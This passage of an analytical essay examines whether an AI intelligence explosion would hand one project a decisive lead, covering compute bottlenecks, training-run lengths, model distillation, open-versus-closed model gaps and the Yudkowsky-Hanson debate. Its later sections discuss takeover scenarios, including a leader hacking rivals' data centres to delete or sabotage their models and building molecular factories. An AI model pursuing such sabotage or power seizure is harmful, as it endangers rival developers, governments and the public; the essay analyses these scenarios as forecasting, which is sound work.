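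Learning from smaller experiments is the most promising route, because it could in principle continue for a long time. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones. But small experiments can mislead. The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so someone who had tried it only on small models would have underestimated it.

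Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation in their second version. A company that can rely on runs a thousandth the size of its largest can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. But a single improvement of this kind only raises the maximum speed of progress. To avoid a limit, the runs that AI researchers can learn from would have to keep shrinking about as fast as the number of AI researchers grew.

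Forethought also argues from history. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.71, because the number of researchers was growing too. At 0.71, ten times as much research labour would roughly make up for a threefold fall in experiments.

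Forethought puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help made a top speed of less than ten times today's pace seem implausible. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. By the table's figures, a thousand times as much labour would speed up research tenfold even at the low end of Forethought's range for σ. If Forethought is right, scarce compute would affect how far an explosion goes more than whether it starts.

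### Training runs that take three months

A company with plenty of chips could still have to wait for its next model. Chan and colleagues write that training runs, which can take three months or more, are probably the most important source of such delays. They found no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes like these would slow an explosion.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the time that training takes. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, which is faster than starting again. They can also use more efficient methods, which reach a given level of ability with less training. If efficiency rose tenfold, a model that took ninety days to train could be reproduced on the same chips in nine. The company would then have to choose between doing that and spending another ninety days on a much better model. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear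 how far either approach can go.

Faster progress would itself be a reason to shorten the runs, because a long run uses methods that are out of date by the time it ends. Suppose a company has a fixed set of chips and can't change its methods during a run. If a run lasts L months and software efficiency doubles every D months, the effective training in a model finished on a given date is proportional to

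L · 2^(−L/D)

A model's effective training is largest when the length of the run, L, is about 1.44 times D, the time efficiency takes to double. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, the best length is about six and a half months. If progress became ten times faster, the best length would be about twenty days. A twenty-day run would then produce a model with more than seven times the effective training of a ninety-day run that ended on the same date.

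Long runs are therefore partly a choice that suits the present pace of progress. The formula still depends on researchers finding and testing better methods every few weeks, so experiments are still needed. It also doesn't help when training depends on feedback from the outside world. An AI can quickly check whether a change makes a program faster, but in fields such as biology, feedback may be slower and more expensive.

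### How strong the feedback is so far

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids estimating σ. It asks instead how much each gain in AI ability has added to research, with all the bottlenecks included. The authors are looking for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

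returns to research × research gained per unit of ability × ability gained from better software

They take the first number to be about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. The third is about 6.5 if ability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make research at least about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

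To estimate the actual figure, the authors compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point. The gain would have had to be more than tenfold to reach the threshold. The authors think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only the engineers' own work, while research also depends on experiments. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the gain from the latest models.

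The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, so the 9 percent would exceed it. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that an acceleration has not begun.

Other results in the paper point to rapidly diminishing returns. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run of one system in 2026, so it doesn't establish a general limit on AI researchers.

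The paper also considers the possibility that better algorithms help only when training runs keep growing, in which case progress on fixed hardware would eventually stop. However, it points out that developers may have found such algorithms because their compute kept growing. A company with no prospect of more chips would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do. In a note for METR (2026), two of its authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

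AI companies could measure σ directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so the paper suggests using AI agents in place of some of the people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Such a survey could rule out a σ near zero, but not much else. Under the formula behind the table, doubling only the number of researchers makes progress 1.38 times as fast if σ is 0.71 and 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1. No manager could tell the difference. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress would be 3.9 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second, so a useful experiment would need very large teams of AI agents.

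## Whether discoveries stay with the leader or spread to rivals

Around 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent. Yudkowsky compares the two to explain why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead. Knowledge spreads between countries, and China was importing techniques that others had already discovered, which is much cheaper than discovering new ones.

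Mutations that improved our ancestors' brains stayed in our ancestors' gene pool, so chimpanzees fell further behind with each improvement. Yudkowsky thinks our ancestors would not have got far ahead if the useful genes had kept spreading to other primates, even if each improvement had made the next one easier. Similarly, an AI project can improve extremely fast without getting far ahead if its rivals get its discoveries soon enough.

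### Local and global takeoff

Yudkowsky describes the extreme form of a local takeoff, in one project, and of a global one, shared by many.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different for projects to exchange what their AIs have learned | Similar enough to trade knowledge, code and algorithms |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Research | Mostly secret | Published or sold |
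| Where an AI's improvements come from | Its own work, after a basic discovery that no other project has | The rest of the world's AIs and researchers |
| Very large AIs | Remain a single agent as they gain hardware | Split into parts with separate goals |
| Laggards | Fall behind until the leader can shut them down | Catch up cheaply, and leaders leave them alone |
| Powerful new abilities | Arrive in a late burst at one project | Appear gradually in many places |
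| Result | A singleton | Plenty of trade and no central control |

These conditions don't have to occur together. A company can keep its research secret and still use much the same design as its rivals, which is roughly how the leading AI companies operate in 2026.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky relied heavily on the argument that AIs with incompatible designs can't easily share what they learn. In his example, two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it, in effect in different languages. He thought it would be easier for a developer to have a new AI learn everything again from a large set of examples than to import another AI's concepts. He asked whether developers could buy a standard database of such content and plug it in. Hardly anything of the kind existed then, but today anyone can download a complete language model.

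Humans might not share in even a global takeoff. AIs could trade improvements with one another, but nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Yudkowsky compares humanity to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Such a country can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbours get rich.

### Hanson's case for sharing

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson treats the question as an economist would treat competition between makers of lawnmowers or mobile phones, and lists factors that affect how far the best firm gets ahead of the others. Leads are larger when firms differ greatly in resources, when earlier wins help with later ones, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They are smaller when firms buy parts from one another, when information leaks, and when shared standards make the leaks easy to use. Yudkowsky agrees with the whole list but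 disagrees with Hanson about which factors would matter most for AI.

Hanson thought the main question was how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture, or basic design, and how much from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge it holds. Content accumulates slowly and many developers can contribute to it, whereas an architectural insight could belong to a single team. Hanson imagined twenty such insights, each making the system twice as effective and so helping it find the next. Together they would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. He saw no sign that so many powerful insights were waiting to be found. AI research seemed to him to be mostly a few old ideas in new combinations.

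Hanson also expected designs to converge. New technologies usually start in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a standard. After that, loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements. He thought futurists tend to forget this because they imagine the future as a self-sufficient tribe. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade with the rest of the world do too, and they start far ahead.

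Hanson's historical evidence came from the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were spread more evenly with each one. Chimpanzees got nothing from human culture, but peoples who took up farming or industry late still gained a great deal. Hanson called this a useful but weak guide, which seems fair for a trend based on three events.

If unequal gains were still a worry, Hanson suggested that AI projects buy shares in one another. He took the idea from the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers who lend to the countries fighting the First World War. A player whose country is under threat can fight or buy control of the attacker. Hanson also warned against describing AI as a total war, because groups that expect one will refuse to share anything, which will convince everyone else that the war is real. Yudkowsky worried about trust, because a group that published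 its improvements would have to believe that no partner was holding back a trick that made that partner's AIs ten times faster.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided.

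Language models have since supported parts of both positions. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, yet transformers trained on huge amounts of text have come much closer to it than he expected. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and language models do. The transformer was the kind of powerful architectural insight he thought was rare. Google published it in 2017, though, and nearly every competitor adopted it, so the largest known improvement in language model design gave nobody a lasting lead.

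By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved somewhat closer to Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had clearly progressed faster, because programmers could use one another's improvements. This and Hanson's argument about standards persuaded him that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". He still leaned towards a local one, mainly because he expected the returns on cognitive reinvestment to be very large.

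### Would the leader sell?

Yudkowsky argues that large enough returns produce a single winner almost regardless of other conditions. He illustrates this with an example so extreme that he didn't find it plausible himself, in which a trick gives its finder superintelligence and molecular factories within five seconds. No rival is likely to discover the same trick in those five seconds, and the finder has no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, when keeping it secret that long would give them the universe. The only exception he allows is that very large minds might inevitably break up into conflicting parts.

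The argument compares how long the finder needs to exploit a discovery with how long rivals need to obtain it. If the finder needs only five seconds, the argument is very hard to dispute, but it fails at the returns researchers have estimated so far. Under the assumptions of Chan and colleagues, fully automated research would take about 17 months to reach ten times today's pace, while developers have recently caught up with one another in four to seven months. If research sped up immediately when AI took it over, the 17 months would shrink, but probably not to less than the few weeks that may separate the leading companies. At these returns, whether a single winner emerged would depend on secrecy and the other conditions.

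A smaller discovery can be more profitable to sell than to keep. Suppose ten AI companies each spend $40 billion a year on compute, and one finds a way to save 1 percent. Using the method would save that company $400 million a year. The other nine would save $3.6 billion a year between them, so the company could earn several times more by selling the method than by using it alone. Yudkowsky's example is Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it to himself.

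But King's readers are not competing with King. If the ten companies want the same customers, a method they all have gives none of them an advantage, and the seller loses its lead. A company might therefore keep a modest discovery secret for ordinary commercial reasons, even if it has no ambition to take over the world. It also has to guess how close its rivals are, because if they will find the method next week anyway, it does better to sell quickly than to keep the secret.

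AI companies have mostly kept their best training methods secret while selling access to the models those methods produce. The income pays for chips, so a leader can't easily stop selling for a year, though it could probably afford to stop for a week.

### Is working alone the fastest route?

Benjamin Hoffman argues in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement will produce a single winner only if it is the fastest route to a better AI. If an AI can improve faster by trading with the rest of the economy, its progress is tied to everyone else's, even if self-improvement is very fast.

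Hoffman's model has two ingredients, software S and hardware H, which together determine the AI's intelligence:

I = S^α · H^β

The AI designs its own software but has to buy its hardware, so it can spend its effort improving its software or working for customers to earn money for chips. The exponents α and β measure how much software and hardware contribute, respectively. Hoffman shows that the AI should spend a share α/(α + β) of its effort on its software. If software and hardware matter equally, that share is half, however expensive the chips are.

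Growth is hyperbolic if α and β add up to more than 1. Suppose both are 0.7, for a sum of 1.4. An AI that trades then improves faster and faster. If it instead cuts itself off and works only on its software, H stays fixed and only the 0.7 for software counts, so each doubling of its intelligence takes longer than the last. The isolated project never has an explosion, and a rival that trades overtakes it.

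But projects can buy chips without sharing their algorithms. Hoffman thinks a single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their algorithms, since anyone could then build a leading AI whenever it was profitable. If they keep their algorithms secret and put most of their effort into them, the leader could still get far ahead. The model also assumes hardware is for sale in any quantity at a steady price. In an explosion that lasted days, an AI could rent existing machines but could not wait for new ones, so trade would help less.

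### Spare hardware helps followers too

The usual argument is that a hardware overhang helps the leader. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave the example of brain emulations that run 10,000 times as fast as people. When a laboratory today shows that it can make chips 50 percent faster, a company must still build a factory before anyone can use the improvement. If the emulations could apply such an improvement immediately, a lead of fifty minutes would give them almost a year of extra thinking time before their rivals had the same improvement.

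The same machines also help whoever comes second. If a new AI runs on ordinary chips, a spy needs to steal only a file, whereas an AI that needed a new kind of chip would also require a factory to make it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of one gigabit a second could carry it to a rival's data centre in a little over two hours, and the rival could start running copies the same day.

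A longer wait for the software lets the leader run more copies, but it also increases the number of possible followers, because more people have machines that can run a stolen copy. In the earlier example, a twenty-year wait lets the same budget run 1,024 copies instead of one. By then, someone with a thousandth of that budget can afford to run one copy.

Rivals with fewer chips would still make progress more slowly. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. If ten times as many researchers make progress four times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, the rival would work at a quarter of the leader's speed and would have to keep stealing the leader's discoveries to keep up.

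How quickly a rival catches up also depends on what it copies. A rival that obtains a finished model can start using it at once. One that learns only the method has to train its own model, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates would take perhaps three months, during which the leader moves on. A rival that learns only that something is possible must also work out how to do it, but even that can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

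### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements compare closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, with open ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better, so an open model could count as having caught up even if its score was slightly lower. When Epoch required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the gap grew to six months.

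The average difference was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

Other comparisons give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, including one that tests finding and exploiting security flaws and one that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate analysis by the UK government's AI institute of models' cyber abilities. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones, which have led its index since 2023.

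| Comparison | Period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open and closed models, cyber (UK institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Open and closed models, cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
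| Chinese and American models, general ability | since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. The later figures are larger, but they come from narrower tests. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models took until July 2024 to match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by that December the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched the much newer GPT-4o. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East in 2026 that the leaders' advantage was shrinking. But in April of that year Epoch quoted Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

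The top companies are closer together. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on its index. By November, leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied on Epoch's index. But models that tie on an index can still differ in what they do well. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a model can catch up with another at coding and still be worse in other fields.

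None of these tests could detect a lead as short as the seven days in Yudkowsky's local scenario. At 14 points a year, seven days of progress is about a quarter of a point. Epoch's uncertainty range for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about ten points wide, although some of that uncertainty affects every model in the same way.

The measurements also leave out models that companies have not released. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, a follower four months behind the company's released models is seven months behind its internal ones. Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap for this reason, and because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems for their own research first, so the internal models matter most for an intelligence explosion.

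### How discoveries get out

Followers have kept within months of the leaders despite having far less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Epoch's Anson Ho concludes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that copying probably can't make up for all of a tenfold difference.

Distillation helps followers the most. A follower asks a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google has complained that somebody sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it reasons. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. That is probably more than enough, since about 4 billion were enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce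 the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

Distillation partly confirms Yudkowsky's prediction, because the follower's AI doesn't import the leader's internal concepts and has to learn everything again from examples. He expected this to keep knowledge from spreading easily between projects, but another AI's answers have turned out to be such good examples that knowledge spreads easily even between different designs.

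Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with about 4 percent as many active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token). The small model scored 84 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent, but only 34 percent on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72 percent. Followers still need their own reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasons well in many settings.

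Ideas spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies, but this doesn't clearly favour followers. Some people have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, while many others move from universities to the richest companies. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders can also read whatever followers publish. Even when a discovery reaches everyone, a tenfold difference in compute remains.

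Theft would transfer the most discoveries at once, and AI is making break-ins cheaper. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A data centre that holds a leading model should be much harder to break into than a browser, and its owner can defend it with better AI than the attackers have. In 2008 Hanson pointed out that if an intelligence explosion took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but has been done before.

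### When AI does the research

The lags in the table come from a period when people did most of the research and companies sold their best models fairly soon, and both may change. The commentator scaling01 also distinguishes two gaps. One is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which is what Epoch measures. The other is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which depends on how fast the follower improves from now on.

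Suppose a follower is four months behind and AI has doubled the leader's pace, roughly as METR estimated for Anthropic. If the follower still works at the old pace, it will need eight months to make the progress that the leader made in the last four. For now, followers can get much of the same help by paying to use the leader's models in their own research. If the leader kept its best model for itself, followers could no longer use it or distill it. Ho expects that within a few years leading companies will gain more from AI research than their rivals, even if the difference in compute stays the same, because they can run more copies of better models.

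Automated research would also remove some of the ways discoveries now reach rivals. AI systems that do research don't move to a competitor for a higher salary or discuss their work socially, and a company could limit knowledge of a new method to a few members of staff. But anyone who stole the model would get its latest discovery and a system that could do further research, whereas a rival that copies a method today still has to hire people who can improve on it.

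A follower might also make many of the same discoveries without a leak. If it is four months behind when the leader automates its research, it might automate its own four months later and then find them itself. Whether four months is too late depends on how far the leader can get in that time.

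## How a lead of months becomes a wide gap, and when the gap lasts

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that once AI does the research, any gap between AI projects can only widen, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Yudkowsky reached much the same conclusion about a local takeoff in 2013, but did not work out how wide the gap would be.

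Suppose two projects share nothing and follow the same growth curve, of any shape, T days apart. The rival is always where the leader was T days ago, so the ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's is the factor by which the leader's ability has grown in the past T days.

### A fixed lead on three curves

If the percentage growth rate is falling, the ratio shrinks towards 1. For example, if ability rises as the cube of time, the ratio is t³/(t − T)³. A project with a one-month lead is then 30 percent ahead after a year and 2.5 percent ahead after ten years. The absolute difference still grows, from about 400 units to about 43,000, so people can disagree about whether the gap is widening just because some measure the ratio and others the difference.

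Under exponential growth, the ratio is constant at 2^(T/D), where D is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a 30-day lead | From a 7-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 1.06 times | 1.01 times |
| 30 days | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 days | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 days | 1,024 times | 5 times |
| 1 day | about a billion times | 128 times |

Of the three kinds of growth compared here, only hyperbolic growth makes the ratio rise without limit. On the curve 1/(c − t), which describes researchers who run on the chips they improve, the leader's ability is 1/(c − t) and the rival's is 1/(c − t + T). Dividing one by the other gives

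(c − t + T)/(c − t)

The top of this fraction never falls below T, while the bottom shrinks to nothing as t approaches c.

| Time left until the curve reaches infinity | Advantage from a 30-day lead | From a 7-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 7 days | 5.3 times | 2 times |
| 1 day | 31 times | 8 times |
| 1 hour | 721 times | 169 times |
| 10 minutes | 4,321 times | 1,009 times |

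Most of the gap opens just before the model reaches infinity. This is a problem for the argument, because hyperbolic models stop matching reality at some point before then. Weaker feedback spreads the growth out a little. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, a seven-day lead becomes a thousandfold gap about twelve hours before infinity, rather than ten minutes before.

The lead in time stays the same on all three curves. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a LessWrong post correcting its author's earlier argument about decisive strategic advantage (DSA), compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that starts three seconds behind stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both cars, as when both projects draw on the same published discoveries, the distance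 grows only slightly and the lead in time shrinks greatly.

### Seven days behind

Yudkowsky wrote that a seven-day lead could become a "technological gulf", but didn't say how large the gulf would be. If it means a thousandfold advantage, the leader has to double its ability ten times in a week, or about once every 17 hours. A tenfold advantage would require doubling about every two days.

In their forecast for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled every 110 days. At that pace, a seven-day lead gives a developer less than 5 percent more effective compute. For that lead to become a thousandfold gap, AI would have to progress more than 150 times as fast as it has recently.

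A thousandfold gap in effective compute is also a smaller advantage than it sounds. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that a million-fold increase might give a developer a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A thousandfold increase takes half as many doublings, so it might mean about thirty times as many researchers, thinking twice as fast. That would be a huge advantage in research, but it's unclear whether it would be enough to shut down a rival.

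Progress also comes in steps. Ord's example is the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises like a staircase, with each step lasting about a tenth of a second. In the AI case, a rival project takes the same steps as the leader seven days later. If each new model takes 90 days, the leader has a better model for seven days, and then the two are level for 83. If each model takes one day, the leader is always seven models ahead. For that lead to be a thousandfold gap, each model would have to be about 2.7 times as good as the last.

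The next table converts Davidson and Houlden's forecast into leads. It assumes an even pace throughout the period and no sharing.

| Progress at the recent pace, and time it takes | Their probability | What a 30-day lead is worth | Gap in effective compute, 30-day lead | 7-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | about 60% | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 years in four months | about 40% | 9 months | 5.6 times | 1.5 times |
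| 10 years in one year | about 20% | 10 months | 6.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 years in four months | about 10% | 2.5 years | 316 times | 3.8 times |

On this forecast, a month's lead would probably be worth at least three months of progress at the recent pace, and possibly much more. That would matter a great deal commercially, and perhaps militarily. A week's lead would be worth little even in the fastest of the four cases. Progress might be much faster than average for a few days at the peak, but Davidson and Houlden don't expect it to average even thirty times the recent pace over a whole year without a major change in how AI works.

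### Ceilings

Suppose the leader's hyperbolic growth stops abruptly at some limit, one day before the curve would have reached infinity. With a 30-day lead, the leader is then 31 times as able as its rival. But the rival is still improving, so the ratio falls to 21 after ten days, 11 after twenty, and 2 after 29. After 30 days the two are equal.

The same thing happens at any ceiling, because the rival reaches it T days after the leader does. A higher ceiling makes the gap wider at its peak but doesn't make it last longer. A gradual ceiling is worse for the leader. In Davidson and Houlden's model, growth slows as software approaches its limit, so the ratio starts to shrink before the leader reaches that limit.

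A rival that has kept up mainly by copying will need longer than T, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for a leader that stops completely. Let u be the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If both the rival's own speed and the share of the gap it can copy each month stay constant, its catch-up time is its original lag multiplied by

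(1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

The rival takes about as long as its original lag to catch up when u is close to zero, and twice as long when u is 3.9, which means copying provides 80 percent of its progress. In Gan's main scenario, a rival six months behind takes twelve months to catch up, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured that percentage. Gan chose it to fit the six and twelve months, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

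So a ceiling gives the leader a window of about T, or perhaps a small multiple of T. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use that window to stop its rivals from catching up.

### From protein structures to molecular factories

In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the leader uses the window to end its dependence on ordinary industry. It works out how proteins fold and orders custom ones to build molecular factories. A small difference in ability can then have enormous consequences, because a project that has only nearly solved protein folding doesn't get the factories. The leader might therefore need much less than a thousandfold advantage.

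AI has since largely solved structure prediction. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. For many proteins its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements, and it was far ahead of every other entry. DeepMind published the method and code in 2021, and by 2022 it had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

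A lot of useful biology followed. Researchers now look up protein structures that might once have taken years to measure. They have also become much better at designing proteins that fold into a chosen shape. David Baker, who pioneered this design work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that Baker's institute had designed by computer.

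But nobody has used these methods to build a molecular factory. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still described atom-by-atom manufacturing as a potential technology that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. Knowing a protein's shape solves only a small part of the problem. The parts of a molecular factory would have to move, fit together and carry out particular reactions, and most would have no close natural counterpart to learn from. AlphaFold was a specialised program that could not do any of this work by itself, so DeepMind's large lead in structure prediction did not carry over to the later steps.

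Those steps also involve laboratory work, which takes up much of a short lead. The fastest laboratories in the scenario deliver in 72 hours, so a project seven days ahead could receive two orders before its rival placed its first. If each project needed ten rounds of ordering and testing, the leader would finish after thirty days and get its factories a week before the rival, however large the gap in software had been at the start. It could widen that gap only if its greater ability let it manage with fewer rounds.

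Yudkowsky's more general answer is that a much cleverer mind would find routes nobody has thought of. People in the nineteenth century didn't foresee nanotechnology, and an agent that searches for unknown opportunities will tend to find the good ones. On this view, the failure of one imagined route is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. But Yudkowsky also worries that this argument seems impossible to defeat, which would make it insensitive to reality, and he says his case is supposed to work without it. The seven-day scenario then needs some other way to restrain competitors within a week.

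### Turning the gap into power

Computer attacks are the most plausible way for a leader to extend its lead, because they need no factories. Chan and colleagues write that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and give cyberspace as their example. A leader that can break into its rivals' data centres might delete their models or secretly sabotage their training runs while it is still ahead.

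Shulman and Armstrong argued in a 2011 abstract on AI arms races that in larger conflicts, a gap of many technological generations matters much more than a gap of one. A country slightly behind in drones can still deter its rival with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if an intelligence explosion left that country many generations behind, the leader might be able to disarm it safely, even though the lead was only a few months long.

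*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead, and doubts that anyone will get one. AI may improve so gradually that no single step is decisive. Military strength may also still depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. In that case, software that doubles in ability every few days is of limited use until factories build the weapons it designs.

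How long a lead would have to be is mostly guesswork. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* starts from the conjecture that a thirty-year lead was enough for world domination during the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years should then be enough. By the same rule, a seven-day lead would be enough only if progress were more than 1,500 times as fast. The author acknowledges that nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution, which is an obvious problem for the conjecture.

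Shulman and Armstrong thought that one government might well get a lead of months or years. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it. AI projects have been much closer together. But the American monopoly on the bomb ended after four years, so even a long lead may not become permanent if the leader is unwilling to use it.

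Chan and colleagues give several reasons why even a superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. Experiments take time, new technologies may need supply chains for specialised materials, and regulations may cause delays. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and computer security, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give other countries more time to respond. In computer security, attack and defence could both speed up. In fields where defence has the advantage, better AI could even make the world more stable.

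Rivals who expect a leader to become unbeatable also have a strong reason to attack before the gap opens. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that states in this position would consider both sabotage and military strikes. A week might be too short for them to notice what was happening, but they probably could if the leader needed months to build weapons.

### Other ways to keep rivals behind

A leader might also try to make its lead last without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a company that is first to automate AI research and uses its temporary lead to buy up most of the world's AI chips. If its better software gets twice as much work out of each chip, the company may be able to pay up to twice as much per chip as its rivals and still make a profit. It can also attract more investment by demonstrating its AI.

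Extra chips could make the lead in time grow. Suppose they let the leader double its ability every three months while its rival takes four. If they start level, the leader is twice as able after one year and four times as able after two. Once software can't be improved any further, a project with ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many copies of the same AI, and its rival can't make up the difference with better software.

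Buying chips takes time, however. Rivals already own or rent many of the existing ones and have no reason to give them up to a competitor that is about to overtake them, and making new ones requires factories. A large advantage in compute also may not be enough. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States has so far not gained a durable lead over China in ability, even though it has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. An advantage in compute might matter more once AI did the research and the leader stopped selling its best models.

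Lobbying is even slower. A company could press for regulations that its competitors would struggle to meet, or try to make the government depend on its services. It would also have to fight off antitrust cases, and the government would have strong security reasons to intervene before the company became more powerful than the government itself.

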